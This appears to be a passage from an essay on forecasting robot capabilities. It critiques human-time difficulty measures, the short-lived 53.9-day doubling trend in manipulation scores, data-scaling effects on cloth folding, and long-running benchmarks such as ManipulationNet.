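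The method may not transfer well to robots. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, argues that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty in robotics. Contest results support this. A humanoid has run for 50 minutes at a pace no person can match, but Benjie Holson's challenge to peel an orange without a tool, which takes a person a minute or two, was still open after the first round of the Humanoid Olympics. Judged by human time, peeling the orange would seem far easier than the run.

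*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes that difficulty has risen fairly steadily with task length over the range tested so far, up to about 30 hours, but that longer tasks need not follow the same pattern. This caution about extrapolation also applies to robotics. A forecaster who has measured ten-minute chores cannot assume that a day's housework is simply a longer version of them.

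The fastest reported trend is in general-purpose AI models that handle objects. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) compares models released between July and October 2026 and finds that their scores on manipulation tasks doubled every 53.9 days. Leaving out each record-setting result in turn gives estimates between 44.3 and 61.1 days, so the trend doesn't depend heavily on any one record. But the whole period is barely long enough for two doublings, which makes it weak evidence about future progress.

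The trend also cannot last. The best models averaged 45 to 48 per cent, so one more doubling would take them close to the maximum of 100 per cent within two months. According to *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, the strongest models usually made partial progress on a task until they ran out of permitted actions or made an error they could not correct, such as knocking an object off the table, so a 48 per cent score does not mean that a model completed about half of its tasks. A robot that clears half the table every time could get the same average score as one that clears the whole table every other time, but a household would notice the difference.

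Some researchers plot ability against the amount of training data rather than the date. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) describes its developers' own tests of a robot-control model. As they trained it on more recordings of robots at work, its handling of fruit improved fairly smoothly, while its folding of crumpled clothes depended much more sharply on the amount of data. The developers suggest that cloth can get into many more intermediate states, so the training has to cover more cases.

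If this pattern is common, early results will mislead forecasters about the harder tasks. A robot might fold clothes badly through several increases in data and then improve quickly, so a trend fitted to the early results would give a date that is much too late. To get a date from the relationship between data and performance, a forecaster would also have to predict how fast companies will collect data, which depends on money and on how many robots are already at work.

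Older contests mostly lacked a fixed set of tasks that many laboratories repeated for years. *ManipulationNet* (2026) describes an attempt to provide one. Its organisers want researchers to begin with a few well-defined physical tasks and add more over several years. They hope the results will eventually form a record of what robots could do at a given time and which abilities were ready for real use.

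This would address the problem of rules that change as robots improve, provided that the organisers keep the first tasks when they add harder ones. It would do less to prevent designs fitted to the test, since a laboratory can practise a known task for as long as it likes. A record that begins in 2026 will also not cover ten years until 2036, leaving only fourteen years before the match that RoboCup has planned for 2050.
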